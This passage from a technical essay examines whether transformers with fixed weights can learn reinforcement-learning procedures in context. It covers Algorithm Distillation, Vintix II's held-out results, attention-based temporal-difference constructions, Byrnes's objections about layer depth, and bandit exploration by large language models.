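Dark Key-to-Door would be a good place to start. Researchers could end every history at the point where the agent reliably finds the key but has not yet learned to go on to the door, and remove any earlier episodes in which it reached the door by luck. They could then give the transformer new tasks and several times as many episodes as the histories contain. Byrnes would be supported if the return stayed near 1, whereas a climb towards 2 would mean that the transformer had found a step missing from all of its training data.

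In a second version, the researchers could leave the lucky visits to the door in the histories and train two transformers, one to imitate actions and one to maximise reward. If only the reward-maximising transformer learned to go to the door, the improvement would come from the training objective, and Byrnes could still be right about imitation.

A transformer might reach the door by accident and then return to it, as it would to any rewarded square under Marks's rule. Ant avoids this problem, because remembering a place doesn't make a robot walk faster. Researchers could stop PPO when the robot can only shuffle forward, then train a transformer on the histories up to that point. To pass, the transformer would have to make the robot walk faster than the last recorded policy does with its random movements removed, and keep improving for as long as PPO does when PPO continues from the same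 point. If the transformer failed, the researchers would need to repeat the test with longer contexts and larger networks before attributing the failure to imitation itself.

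## Does the learned procedure work on unfamiliar tasks?

Most published tests on new tasks involve much smaller changes than the one Marks proposed, from Dark Room to keys and boxes. Four degrees of unfamiliarity make them easier to compare, with Dark Room as the example:

- A new goal in a known environment: the room, the moves and the reward stay the same, but the goal is on a square where it never was in training.
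- New rules in a known family: the task is of a familiar kind, but the world responds differently in detail. The room may have walls in new places, or a move may carry the agent two squares.
- A new family: the agent observes and moves as before but has to do another kind of thing, such as unlocking a box.
- New kinds of observation and action: the agent receives camera images instead of coordinates, or controls the joints of a leg instead of choosing among five moves.

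*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes a typical test with new goals. The researchers train on 80 of the 100 possible goals in a 10 by 10 Dark Room and test on the other 20. The Watermaze and Dark Key-to-Door experiments also test new goals. In Dark Room, Marks's rule would be enough for a good score.

Random tasks are a convenient source of new rules. For each task, a program randomly sets the reward for every action in every situation and where the action leads. *RL³* (2023) trained networks on random tasks with ten situations and five actions, then tested them on tasks whose outcomes the program drew from a different distribution. An agent that repeats an action in the same situation reaches the same next situation both times with an average probability of 18% in training and 36% in testing. The Adaptive Agent's test tasks, which came from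 the same generator as its training tasks, also count as having new rules.

Tests on new families of tasks are harder to find. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Minigrid, a collection of small grid games. It trains on 400 tasks of each known type and tests on 20 new tasks of that type. It also tests on four types of game that were not in the training data. These four count as a new family, but their observations have the same symbolic format as those in training.

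### The reversed bandit

Laskin and colleagues included one test with misleading training conditions, a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls per trial. The reward was mostly under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, but mostly under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing.

The experiment compared a transformer trained on UCB's learning histories with an RL² network trained for reward and a transformer trained only on expert behaviour. Under the training conditions, the first two learned reliably, while the expert-only transformer did somewhat better than guessing. After the reversal, only the transformer trained on UCB's histories could still learn. Replacing RL²'s original recurrent network with a transformer generally did not improve results.

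On the scale above, this test is a smaller change than a new goal. Even-numbered arms were good in about 5% of the training trials, so the test changed only how often each kind of trial occurred.

A simplified version shows how much the reversal should reduce the agent's reward. Suppose exactly one arm gives any reward, and it gives a reward of 1 on every pull. An agent that finds this arm keeps pulling it.

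| Search strategy | Average reward in training | Average reward after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Odd arms first, then even arms | 97.75 | 93.25 |
| All ten arms in random order | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Odd arms only | 93.1 | 4.9 |

The best strategy for the training trials is to try the odd arms first, and it still works well after the reversal, so the reversal alone can't explain why RL² failed to learn. RL² may have learned something like a habit of never trying the even arms. An agent with that habit scores less than 5 points below the best strategy in training, so training for reward corrects it only weakly.

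A transformer that imitates UCB is less likely to do so. All of UCB's histories include pulls of even arms, and UCB chooses arms based only on the results so far, so the correct prediction for a given history is the same whichever arm is good.

The experiment is good evidence that imitating a general-purpose teacher can protect a network from the effects of a lopsided set of training tasks. It is weaker evidence for imitation in general, since the expert-only transformer also learned by imitation and failed. Training RL² on odd and even arms equally often might also have removed the problem.

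### One network in ten domains

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, tested a single network on much more varied tasks. It has 928 million parameters and trained on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks:

| Domain | What the agent controls | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | a robot arm | 45 |
| Kinetix | machines in two-dimensional physics puzzles | 42 |
| SinerGym | heating and cooling in buildings | 22 |
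| CityLearn | energy use in a group of houses | 20 |
| MetaDrive | a car | 17 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | a simulated industrial plant | 16 |
| Bi-DexHands | two robot hands | 15 |
| HumEnv | a humanoid body | 12 |
| MuJoCo | simple simulated bodies | 11 |
| ControlGym | aircraft, cables and physical processes | 9 |

The network trains like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, with a demonstrator's actions as the labels. The steps in its context are in random order, so it has to use them as evidence about the task rather than continue a trend of improvement.

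The researchers held back 46 tasks from training, not counting altered-physics versions of the 11 MuJoCo tasks. They scored each task on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the demonstrator's level. In one of two tests, the network's context contained 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations from the new task. The network averaged over 75% in four domains: 102% in MetaDrive, 100% in ControlGym, 92% in SinerGym and 78% in CityLearn.

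A test that starts with demonstrations in the context is a test of imitation. The demonstrations show the network what to do, so it can succeed without exploring or paying attention to the results of its own actions. Only a test that starts with an empty context involves trial and error. The network then has to produce its own evidence and work out from the rewards what to do differently, as A3C or PPO would.

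The medians below come from the scores for individual held-out tasks, which Polubarov and colleagues round to the nearest 10%.

| Domain | Degree of unfamiliarity | Median with demonstrations | Median from an empty context | Tasks at 80% or more from an empty context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | new rules | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| MetaDrive | new rules (road maps) | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
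| MuJoCo | new rules (gravity, viscosity) | 100% | 100% | 11 of 11 |
| ControlGym | mostly new rules | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| SinerGym | new rules (weather) | 100% | 90% | 7 of 11 |
| CityLearn | new rules (months) | 80% | 80% | 4 of 4 |
| Kinetix | mostly a new family | 30% | 25% | 1 of 6 |
| Meta-World | new family | 90% | 10% | 0 of 5 |
| HumEnv | new goal | 10% | 10% | 0 of 3 |
| Bi-DexHands | mostly a new family | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

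The network reached at least 80% on 23 of the 46 non-MuJoCo tasks when it started with an empty context, and on 29 when it was given demonstrations. Nearly all of its successes without demonstrations were on tasks with new rules in a known family.

Polubarov and colleagues stress that in eight of the ten domains, the network did about as well without demonstrations as with them. It could do so without learning during the trial, because if a new road map calls for the same driving as the old ones, the network can drive well from the first episode. On the training tasks, it was already close to the demonstrator's level in the first episode in four domains. The paper plots improvement across episodes only for the training tasks and gives a single score for each held-out task, so it does not separate learning during the trial from skill the network already had.

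The MuJoCo scores are also measured against a demonstrator that probably hadn't trained for the altered physics. It scores 1,000 at balancing a pendulum under normal physics but only 222 under altered physics. A network can match that by repeating behaviour learned under normal physics, whereas one that adapted to the change might have far exceeded 100% of the demonstrator's score.

Meta-World is more informative because the demonstrations made a large difference on three of the five tasks. They raised the score from 60% to 100% for locking a door, from 20% to 90% for unlocking one, and from 10% to 100% for inserting a hand into a hole. On the other two tasks, the network scored about 0% with or without them. Polubarov and colleagues point out that some researchers argue adaptation to these five tasks can't be expected without extra information.

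That defence does not cover the 45 Meta-World tasks from training. When the researchers tested the network on these with new target positions and an empty context, its interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, was 85%. That was 3 points higher than REGENT, an earlier system that had 100 expert episodes for each task. The plain average was about 71%. On five of the tasks, including pushing a coffee cup and inserting a peg, the network scored about 0% from an empty context and 100% with demonstrations. It had learned these skills in training, but its own attempts did not give it the information it needed to use them. Polubarov and colleagues similarly conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they know but still limited in exploring.

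Even a small change on this scale can be difficult, as in HumEnv. The body and the observations stay the same, and only the goal is new, such as standing with the arms stretched out or doing the splits. The network scored between 0% and 20%. It also did poorly on many of the HumEnv tasks it had trained on, so unfamiliarity only partly explains the low scores.

This network cannot handle new kinds of observation and action, because each group of tasks with the same format has its own input and output layers. One held-out Bi-DexHands task, in which one hand passes an object to the other, has a format that no training task shares. The network could not attempt it, so the researchers counted it as 0%.

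The first version of the system, *Vintix*, used Algorithm Distillation and did worse on unfamiliar tasks. With demonstrations, the new version scored 63 points higher on the five Meta-World tasks. Polubarov and colleagues changed the training method and used about three times as much data, so the comparison does not show how much the method contributed.

### Random tasks and the price of generality

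If a network's training tasks have something in common, the network can memorize it instead of learning to discover it. For example, if every task takes place in the same room, the network can store the room's layout in its weights and never learn how to explore a new room. One remedy is to vary the tasks so much that this memorization no longer helps.

OmniRL, a 2025 system, takes this approach. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), a generator produces a huge number of artificial tasks with random rules and rewards. A transformer then trains on interaction histories from different types of policy and has to adapt using only its context. The random tasks described earlier have ten situations and five actions, so a task of that size allows 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways to assign an action to each situation. A stored solution for one task is almost useless on the next, so the network can do well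 only by finding out what the actions do.

Earlier experiments fit this reasoning, since Algorithm Distillation and the Adaptive Agent both did better on new tasks after training on more tasks. But these experiments only varied the number of tasks within a single family. They support the idea that variety discourages memorisation, but they don't show that enough variety produces a procedure that works on other families.

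Training only on random tasks also makes an agent slower, because it can't assume that "right" does the same thing in every square of Dark Room. Trying all five actions in all 81 squares takes at least 405 steps, or 21 episodes, while four episodes are enough for someone who knows the rules. The reversed bandit has the same trade-off. Searching the arms in random order earns 2.25 less per trial than trying the odd arms first when the odd arms are usually good, but 2.25 more when the even arms are.

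An agent can reduce this drawback if it can learn early on from its context which assumptions hold. After seeing "right" work the same way in a dozen squares, it could reasonably expect the same in the next one. But it will learn to make that inference only if some of its training tasks have such regularities, and a generator that chooses every outcome independently will almost never produce a room where neighbouring squares connect. So as well as being varied, the training tasks need to resemble the ones the agent will meet, at least in the kinds of regularity they contain.

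OmniRL works only in discrete environments, where the situations and actions form a list of separate options, so it cannot directly use continuous quantities such as joint angles. The method in *ICR-RL* handles both discrete and continuous tasks by reusing a general-purpose transformer that predicts numbers from examples and has never trained on reinforcement-learning data. But people designed the reinforcement-learning procedure around that transformer, so the method's success would not show that a transformer can learn such a procedure.

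### A theory of transfer between domains

*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why one set of weights might work in several domains. It covers only the part of reinforcement learning that estimates each situation's value, V(s). This is how much reward an agent can expect from that situation if it keeps to its current policy.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for this, compares each estimate with what happened next. If the agent was in situation sⱼ, received reward rⱼ and moved to sⱼ₊₁, the error in its estimate is

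bⱼ = rⱼ + γV(sⱼ₊₁) − V(sⱼ).

The version of the method that He and colleagues use then corrects the value of every situation in proportion to its similarity to the ones in the record:

V_new(s) = V(s) + α Σⱼ bⱼ κ(sⱼ, s).

Here α sets the size of the correction, and κ, called a kernel, measures how similar two situations are. He and colleagues use κ(x, y) = exp(x·y/δ), where x and y are lists of numbers describing the situations and δ is a constant. Attention compares entries in nearly the same way, so a layer of a suitable transformer can carry out one correction.

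Suppose an agent goes from situation A to situation B, where it receives a reward of 1 and stops. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.5, the similarity between A and B is 0.5, and the similarity of each to itself is 1. All estimates start at zero, so the first errors are 0 for A and 1 for B. The first layer raises the value of A to 0.25 and the value of B to 0.5. The errors are now 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the second layer raises the values to 0.475 for A and 0.8 for B. The correct values are 0.9 and 1. More layers bring the estimates closer to them without changing the weights.

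A proof by He and colleagues shows that an L-layer transformer can, with a fixed set of weights, carry out exactly L corrections on any record of a given length. The same weights can work in different domains if one kernel can represent the value functions of all of them. Formally, the functions must lie in the same reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is roughly the set of functions built by adding up that kernel's similarity curves.

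The theorem's assumptions make it much narrower than a result about a general learner. The transformer estimates values but does not choose better actions or explore. Every domain must represent each situation as a list of numbers of the same length. He and colleagues constructed the weights by hand, so the theorem shows that such weights exist but not that training would find them. The construction adds a constant error to all the values, and the method can fail when the kernel does not suit the task or when values change abruptly between similar situations.

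In tests on several Meta-World tasks, such as placing an object on a shelf and pressing a button, the construction's errors stabilized as the theory predicts. All of these tasks use the same robot arm, so on the scale used here they are new families with familiar observations, though the paper calls them separate domains.

He and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirsch and others as initial evidence that a learned procedure can handle new kinds of observation and action. Kirsch and others trained a transformer only on Ant, a simulated robot, and it could adapt in context to other simulated bodies and to CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. This is a much larger change from the training task than any in the Vintix II experiments, though adapting to CartPole does not mean learning it as well as PPO would.

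### A test that could settle the question

Researchers could train a network on many types of Minigrid game, leaving out every game with keys or locked boxes, and then test it on those games from an empty context. The symbols for keys and boxes would have to appear in training with some other use, so that only the type of game is new. Each trial should last several hundred episodes, and the researchers should report the return for every episode.

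A test on unfamiliar games would need three comparisons. A copy of the network that receives no rewards would show how much of the score comes from existing skill. A copy with demonstrations in its context would show whether the network can carry out the solution at all. PPO, starting from scratch on each game, would show how quickly and how well an ordinary algorithm learns the game.

If the network's return rose during the trial with rewards but stayed flat without them, and it reached PPO's final score in fewer episodes than PPO, the network would have a learning procedure that beats an ordinary algorithm on a new family of tasks. The result would need to hold for several families, because one might resemble the training games. If only the copy given demonstrations succeeded, the network would have the same weakness as on the Meta-World tasks, where it could use a solution but not find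 one.

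## How much learning can happen while the weights stay fixed?

An agent that keeps improving for hundreds of episodes must store what it learns somewhere. If its weights can't change, it has to use its activations, the numbers it computes from its context. Liang and Lai showed that activations can carry out reinforcement-learning updates. The dispute is about how many updates they can carry out, because a transformer has limited layers and context, while an algorithm such as DQN may update its weights millions of times.

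### One update in one layer

In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, a list of numbers φ(s), called features, describes each situation s. The value estimate is V(s) = w·φ(s), which multiplies each feature by an adjustable number from the list w and adds up the results. Given a log of n steps, the algorithm updates w like this:

w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼ φ(sⱼ), where δⱼ = rⱼ + γ w·φ(sⱼ₊₁) − w·φ(sⱼ)

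The error δⱼ and the step size α have the same meaning as in He and colleagues' theorem.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out exactly one such update. (This is a different group from the one that trained networks on bandits in 2016.) Their transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and weights each entry by its raw match score.

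In their construction, each entry in the input holds the features of a situation, the discounted features of the next one, and a slot y that starts out holding the reward. A final entry holds the features of the situation whose value we want, with 0 in its slot. With the right attention weights, each layer changes the slots as follows:

yᵢ ← yᵢ + (α/n) Σⱼ yⱼ φ(sⱼ)·(γφ(sᵢ₊₁) − φ(sᵢ))

When w is zero, every error equals the reward, so the slots begin with the correct errors. Each layer then turns them into the errors for the updated w. In the final entry, the same calculation accumulates the negative of the value estimate, and the output flips the sign. The network holds only the errors and the estimate that follow from w, not w itself.

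Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, followed by the goal. The log records one walk through it, and the only reward is 1, for the step from C to the goal. Each square has its own feature, γ is 0.9 and α/n is 1. In the first layer, only the last step has an error, which is 1, so the value of C rises to 1. In the second layer, the step from B to C has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the value of B rises to 0.9.

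| After layer | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each layer passes information about the reward back one square. In a longer corridor, a three-layer network would therefore give a square four steps from the goal a value of 0, even if the log repeated the walk a hundred times.

Wang and colleagues also constructed TD(λ), a different algorithm that can avoid this limit. In TD(λ), each error also updates the situations visited earlier, by an amount that shrinks with every step back. If the amount is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, a single layer gives A, B and C their correct values.

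### What training finds

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to estimate values on 4,000 randomly generated chains of situations. The outer algorithm, itself a form of temporal-difference learning, pushed the network towards good estimates without constraining how it produced them. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the construction, apart from their overall scale. The same network could have carried out residual gradient, a related method that usually works less well, but training did not produce that method.

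This is unusually direct evidence that a network can acquire a real learning algorithm, because the researchers could read the algorithm off the weights. But the network was trained with temporal-difference learning and learned to do temporal-difference learning, so the experiment does not show that training can produce a better kind of algorithm than the one that trained the network. The in-context algorithm also did not appear when the tasks varied too little, either because the chains always behaved the same way or because the features never changed.

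The accompanying proof covers a single layer. It identifies a set of weight settings, some of which carry out the update, and shows that once the weights are in this set, the average training step keeps them there. It does not show that training reaches the set.

Liang and Lai went further. Their transformers also help to choose actions, and they proved that training can reach the right weights. They built one-layer transformers for two standard algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic also estimates values, but uses them to adjust a separate set of action probabilities.

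The SARSA transformer receives a log of 20 steps and the current list w, and outputs the updated list. A program uses the updated list to choose the next 20 actions, then puts the list and the new log into the next input. This loop can run for any number of updates while the transformer's weights stay the same.

The researchers trained their transformers to reproduce the updates of the two algorithms on 5,000 random tasks with nine situations and four actions. On 100 new tasks, the transformers' returns rose from near random play towards the best possible, closely following those of the original algorithms. The SARSA transformer also found the shortest safe path in a task with a cliff, unlike the random tasks in training.

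According to their theorem, training converges to the construction exponentially fast if the training tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to it. The theorem assumes linear attention and infinitely small training steps. In the experiments, a transformer with one ordinary softmax attention head did not match the original algorithm. The actor-critic version also failed to learn the exact update when the researchers replaced a pre-computed part of its input with raw features.

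These transformers could not be expected to outperform their teachers, because they were trained to reproduce the teachers' updates. They fell short of the best possible return by about as much as the teachers did. But they show that a transformer with fixed weights can make a long series of updates, each building on the last, if something outside the network passes each result to the next step.

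### What imitation guarantees over a whole trial

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, studied how well training by imitation works when the transformer then acts for a whole trial. An expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate, and a possibly different algorithm collects the logs. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the transformer's total reward differs from that of the algorithm it learns to imitate by at most

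c T² √R · (√(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε).

T is the number of steps in a trial, and n is the number of training histories. N measures the variety of algorithms the network can represent, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and ε measures how far the best available network is from the target. The constant c does not depend on the task.

R is the distribution ratio, which measures how much the expert's behaviour differs from the behaviour in the logs. In Algorithm Distillation both come from the same algorithm, so R is 1. Suppose the expert always takes the same one of five actions, while the logs come from an agent that chooses at random. The expert is five times as likely as the agent to take that action at each step, so over 20 steps R is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The number of histories needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to R. If the expert produces at least a tenth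 of the histories, R can't exceed 10.

The guarantee holds only for the kinds of task and log that the transformer saw in training (the pre-training distribution). Lin and colleagues prove that some transformer approximates the expert on every possible log, but they don't prove that training would find it. In their early experiments, the trained transformers did poorly when the rewards shifted or the trials were longer than in training.

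The factor T² also makes the guarantee weak for long trials. With everything else fixed, a trial ten times as long needs 10,000 times as many histories to keep the same bound on the difference in total reward. In a bandit experiment with trials of 200 pulls and 100,000 histories, T²/√n is already about 126, before multiplying by the factor for network size. The total reward cannot exceed 200, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. Yet the transformer's results overlapped with those of UCB, the algorithm it imitated, so the weak guarantee is not evidence that long trials are infeasible.

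The proofs also give network sizes that are sufficient, though smaller networks might work. For LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that predicts payouts from features, the number of layers in the proof grows roughly with the square root of the trial's length, so a trial 100 times as long takes about ten times as many layers. For UCB-VI, an algorithm that plans in worlds with a fixed list of situations, 2H + 8 layers are enough to approximate it over episodes of H steps. That is 48 layers for 20-step episodes like those in Dark Room. With more episodes, the proof uses wider layers but not more of them.

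Lin and colleagues point out that a transformer trained by imitation can at best match its expert. They suggest that one trained by interacting with tasks might surpass the expert, but they leave this to future work.

An agent that learns for a long time must also forget what is no longer true. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to rewards that change during a trial. They measure dynamic regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the action that is best at that moment. LinUCB's regret can grow in proportion to T, because it goes on trusting old rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer can restart its learning when necessary, which keeps the main part of its regret to about

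min{√(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T},

where J is the number of stretches without a change and Δ is the total size of the changes. With four stretches in 10,000 steps, √(JT) is 200, or 2% of the steps. This leaves out constants, logarithms and the error from imperfect imitation, which again grows with T². In the proof, the restarts need no additional layers, but the width of one part of each layer grows somewhat faster than the length of the trial. In the experiments, the researchers report, transformers matched or even outperformed existing expert algorithms. Fixed weights therefore don't by themselves prevent an agent from discarding outdated lessons.

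### Byrnes's deep-Q example

Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates, but he doubts that they can replace millions. In his thought experiment, researchers train a transformer on a record of DQN learning the Atari game Breakout, from random weights through a million iterations. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes predicts that it would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to the point where it played far better than DQN ever did in the training data, and in quite different ways.

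He contrasts the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every possible computer program and would need unlimited computing power.

| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses it can choose from | every algorithm a computer could run | everything a forward pass can compute, for any setting of the weights |
| What it has to imitate | DQN, including its weight updates | DQN, including its weight updates |
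| Result with unlimited data | DQN itself | the forward pass closest to DQN |

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, which produces one action or one piece of text. Byrnes doesn't expect a single pass to contain another network's design, its update rule and the effects of a million updates. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps.

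The contexts in Algorithm Distillation are far shorter than such a history. The figures below count three tokens per step, one each for the observation, the action and the reward. Breakout's observations are images, so its real totals would be higher.

| Record | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four episodes of Dark Room | 80 | 240 |
| A3C's full history on one Dark Key-to-Door task, with one actor | 100,000 | 300,000 |
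| A million steps of DQN | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| The next 10 million moves | 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 |

The million-step record is 12,500 times as long as the four episodes. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so it would need about 156 million times as many comparisons for the longer record. But Byrnes's answer would be the same even if all 10 million moves fit in the context, so a longer context alone would not settle the disagreement.

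Byrnes's deeper objection is that transformers have too few layers. Later steps of learning build on earlier ones, and within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The corridor example shows the effect on a small scale. One of Byrnes's readers put the limit at roughly one step of gradient descent per layer, regardless of context length or training method. If that is right, the problem is the transformer's design, and training for reward would not solve it either. Byrnes's best argument therefore applies equally to the Adaptive Agent, although he blames imitation in the title of his article.

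The argument depends on the steps having no shortcut. A bandit algorithm that adjusts its estimate after every pull makes a million updates in a million pulls, but the result is close to an average, which one attention layer can compute directly. TD(λ) similarly shortens the corridor calculation. Algorithm Distillation also needs far fewer episodes than its source algorithm. No general shortcut is known for discoveries that make sense only after earlier ones, and these are the discoveries Byrnes cares about.

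### Three ways around the layers

**Writing text.** Reasoning models get around the limit on a single forward pass by writing down intermediate results. A result from the last layer is written as text, which the first layer reads on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out a chain of up to a million dependent steps, instead of 100. A model could also leave itself a note on where to look the next time it meets a certain kind of bug.

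However, text carries little information per token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, so writing out a million weights at 16 bits each would take nearly a million tokens. Doing this after each of a million updates would take nearly a trillion tokens, which is impractical. A model that wrote down only its conclusions would need far fewer, provided it could use them afterwards. The transformers in Algorithm Distillation can't write text at all, because they output only actions.

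**Stored activations.** A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, and these influence later tokens much as weights do. In linear attention, the equivalence is exact:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

Here q is the current query, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the stored key and value of entry j. The bracketed sum on the right is a matrix that acts on the query as a weight matrix would, and every new entry in the log changes it. One defender of in-context learning therefore sees no difference in principle between updating weights and adding entries to the log.

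But the store doesn't remove the limit set by the number of layers. A token's stored entry at the third layer reflects only two layers of processing, and only the higher layers of later tokens can use the results of deeper processing. The defender agreed and relied on written text to carry those results back to the first layer.

A recurrent network passes its internal state from one step to the next, so the chain of dependent steps can grow with the length of the trial. One proposal in the discussion would give a transformer a larger recurrent state by letting its first layer read the last layer's result for the previous token. The weights would then only need to contain a learning rule, while the state held whatever the agent had learned. Liang and Lai's loop has a similar separation on a small scale. The transformer contains the update rule, and 36 numbers outside it hold what it has learned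 about the task.

Byrnes concedes that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate another network with a billion weights. He strongly believes that training would never find such a solution in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original algorithm. Neither belief has been proved. The constructions show that a simple update needs very little machinery, at least when the value estimate is a weighted sum of features. DQN has to adjust many layers of weights at once, which is much harder to reproduce.

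### Learning linear algebra from the context

Byrnes uses another thought experiment to argue that written notes are not enough. Suppose a company trains a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then puts several textbooks on the subject into the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

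In linear algebra, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through this whole chain on each forward pass before it could write one useful word. Byrnes argues that its own notes wouldn't help, because on the next pass they would be just as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. A person with the same books could learn the subject in weeks or months, because her brain changes as she studies. If she sent her finished notes back to her earlier self, her earlier self would still have to do most of the work.

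The defender replied that some explanations might be good enough for a model to process within a few layers. A model could describe a matrix using concepts it already represents, and store a useful representation of the new concept at the end of the description for later passes to build on. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try others when one fails. The defender admitted that this might be messy and extremely inefficient, but said the same of how people developed linear algebra.

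The disagreement is about whether a short text can replace a long chain of prerequisites. For many concepts it clearly can. A person can use the rule "multiply the length by the width" without deriving it, and a model that reads such a rule needs only the steps to apply it. But Byrnes's prediction is about extending the theory behind a rule, which is much harder than applying the rule. The defender also doubts that AI research requires learning on this scale, since existing fields already supply most of the concepts.

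Byrnes says that nobody has done the experiment. As indirect evidence, he points to the billions of dollars a year that AI companies spend on training data, which would make sense if models could only really understand what is in their weights. But the spending would also make sense if models could learn from their context using more compute, because storing common knowledge in the weights once takes less compute than rereading it for every task.

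### Learners that run past their training length

Experiments with trials longer than those in training have had mixed results. The small recurrent network that imitated 50 steps of UCB reportedly kept learning until step 100. When trained on at most six episodes per trial, the Adaptive Agent stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Lin and colleagues' transformers did badly on longer trials, while Liang and Lai's kept following their teachers over long series of updates.

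Differences in input length could explain these results. Liang and Lai's transformer always receives an input of the same size, and every update requires the same calculation. A transformer that reads an ever longer log must handle positions and amounts of evidence that it never encountered in training. If this is the reason for the results, learning an update rule from short stretches and applying it repeatedly would work better for long trials than imitating whole histories. The four experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

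A transformer can handle a log longer than its training logs, within the range that training covers. Wang and colleagues tested a 15-layer transformer on 300 random value-estimation tasks, and its error fell as the log grew. But the longer log only supplied more data for one estimate, and didn't require a series of discoveries that depend on each other. None of these experiments comes close to the decades-long career or the million games of self-play that Byrnes has in mind.

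### Impossible, inefficient or untested

A single forward pass can't carry out an arbitrarily long chain of steps if each step needs the result of the last and there is no shortcut. A transformer also can't use information that has dropped out of its context, unless later entries still contain traces of it. These limits apply to a transformer that only outputs actions, but they don't rule out prolonged learning with fixed weights, because a program can feed a network's outputs back into it, as Liang and Lai did.

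Copying every weight update of a large network into text would be possible but very inefficient. Attending to tens of millions of tokens for every move would also take a lot of compute. At some point it becomes more efficient to change the weights, which is a separate way to retain learning. Nobody has shown where that point lies for a learner that writes down its conclusions instead of its weight updates.

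It is also unknown whether training can produce a network that makes a series of discoveries, each building on the last. A suitable test would vary the length of the series while changing little else. Researchers could create a game with a row of buttons whose rules change from trial to trial, so that the network could not store them in its weights. The rule for each new button would refer to earlier buttons, so a player could not understand the tenth without understanding several of the others.

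The researchers could use reward to train four learners of similar size: a transformer that outputs only actions, the same transformer with room to write notes, a recurrent network with a large state, and a network that also updates its weights during the trial. They would need to test all four on longer chains and in much longer trials than those used in training, and record how many buttons each learned to use and how much computation it needed.

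If the first transformer stopped improving at a point that depended on its number of layers, while the one with notes improved far past that point, the limit would lie in the single forward pass, and writing notes would overcome it. If the notes worked but needed a thousand times as much computation as updating the weights, Byrnes would be wrong that this kind of learning is impossible but could still be right that it is impractical. The strongest support for his position would come if only the learner with changing weights kept improving, and larger networks and more training did not help the other three.

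## Do language models learn from their own trial and error?

Large language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, without any rewards. Before a model attempts a new task, its training text may already have covered the UCB algorithm, people learning from their mistakes, and the task itself. The model can then use trial and error within a context or during a training run. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the model learned something from its attempts or had already learned it.

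### Exploring without training for it

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the game and the results so far, and the model chose the next button. Most games lasted 100 rounds.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 often settled on a button too early. In more than 60% of its 500-round games, it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. More rounds would not have helped, because an agent gets no new evidence about a button it has stopped pressing.

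The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room to reason before answering, and a summary of each button's press count and average payout. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, it never pressed the best button in the second half of 3% of games, compared with 12% when it had a raw list of results instead of the summary. On a scale from 0 for a poor button to 1 for the best one, the median game scored lower with the summary (0.54) than without it (0.65), because the model kept trying all the buttons. Getting stuck less often increases reward only in longer games.

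Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar weakness in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models played 64 ten-button bandits, with 50 presses on each. Even the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only 65% of the buttons on average. When they couldn't reason before choosing, all the models tried about 25%. They soon settled on the best of the few buttons they had tried. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action earned little reward.

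The largest model could describe a better strategy but usually did not follow it. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out UCB, which gives a button a higher score the less the agent has tried it, then calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the highest-scoring button it had already tried 58% of the time.

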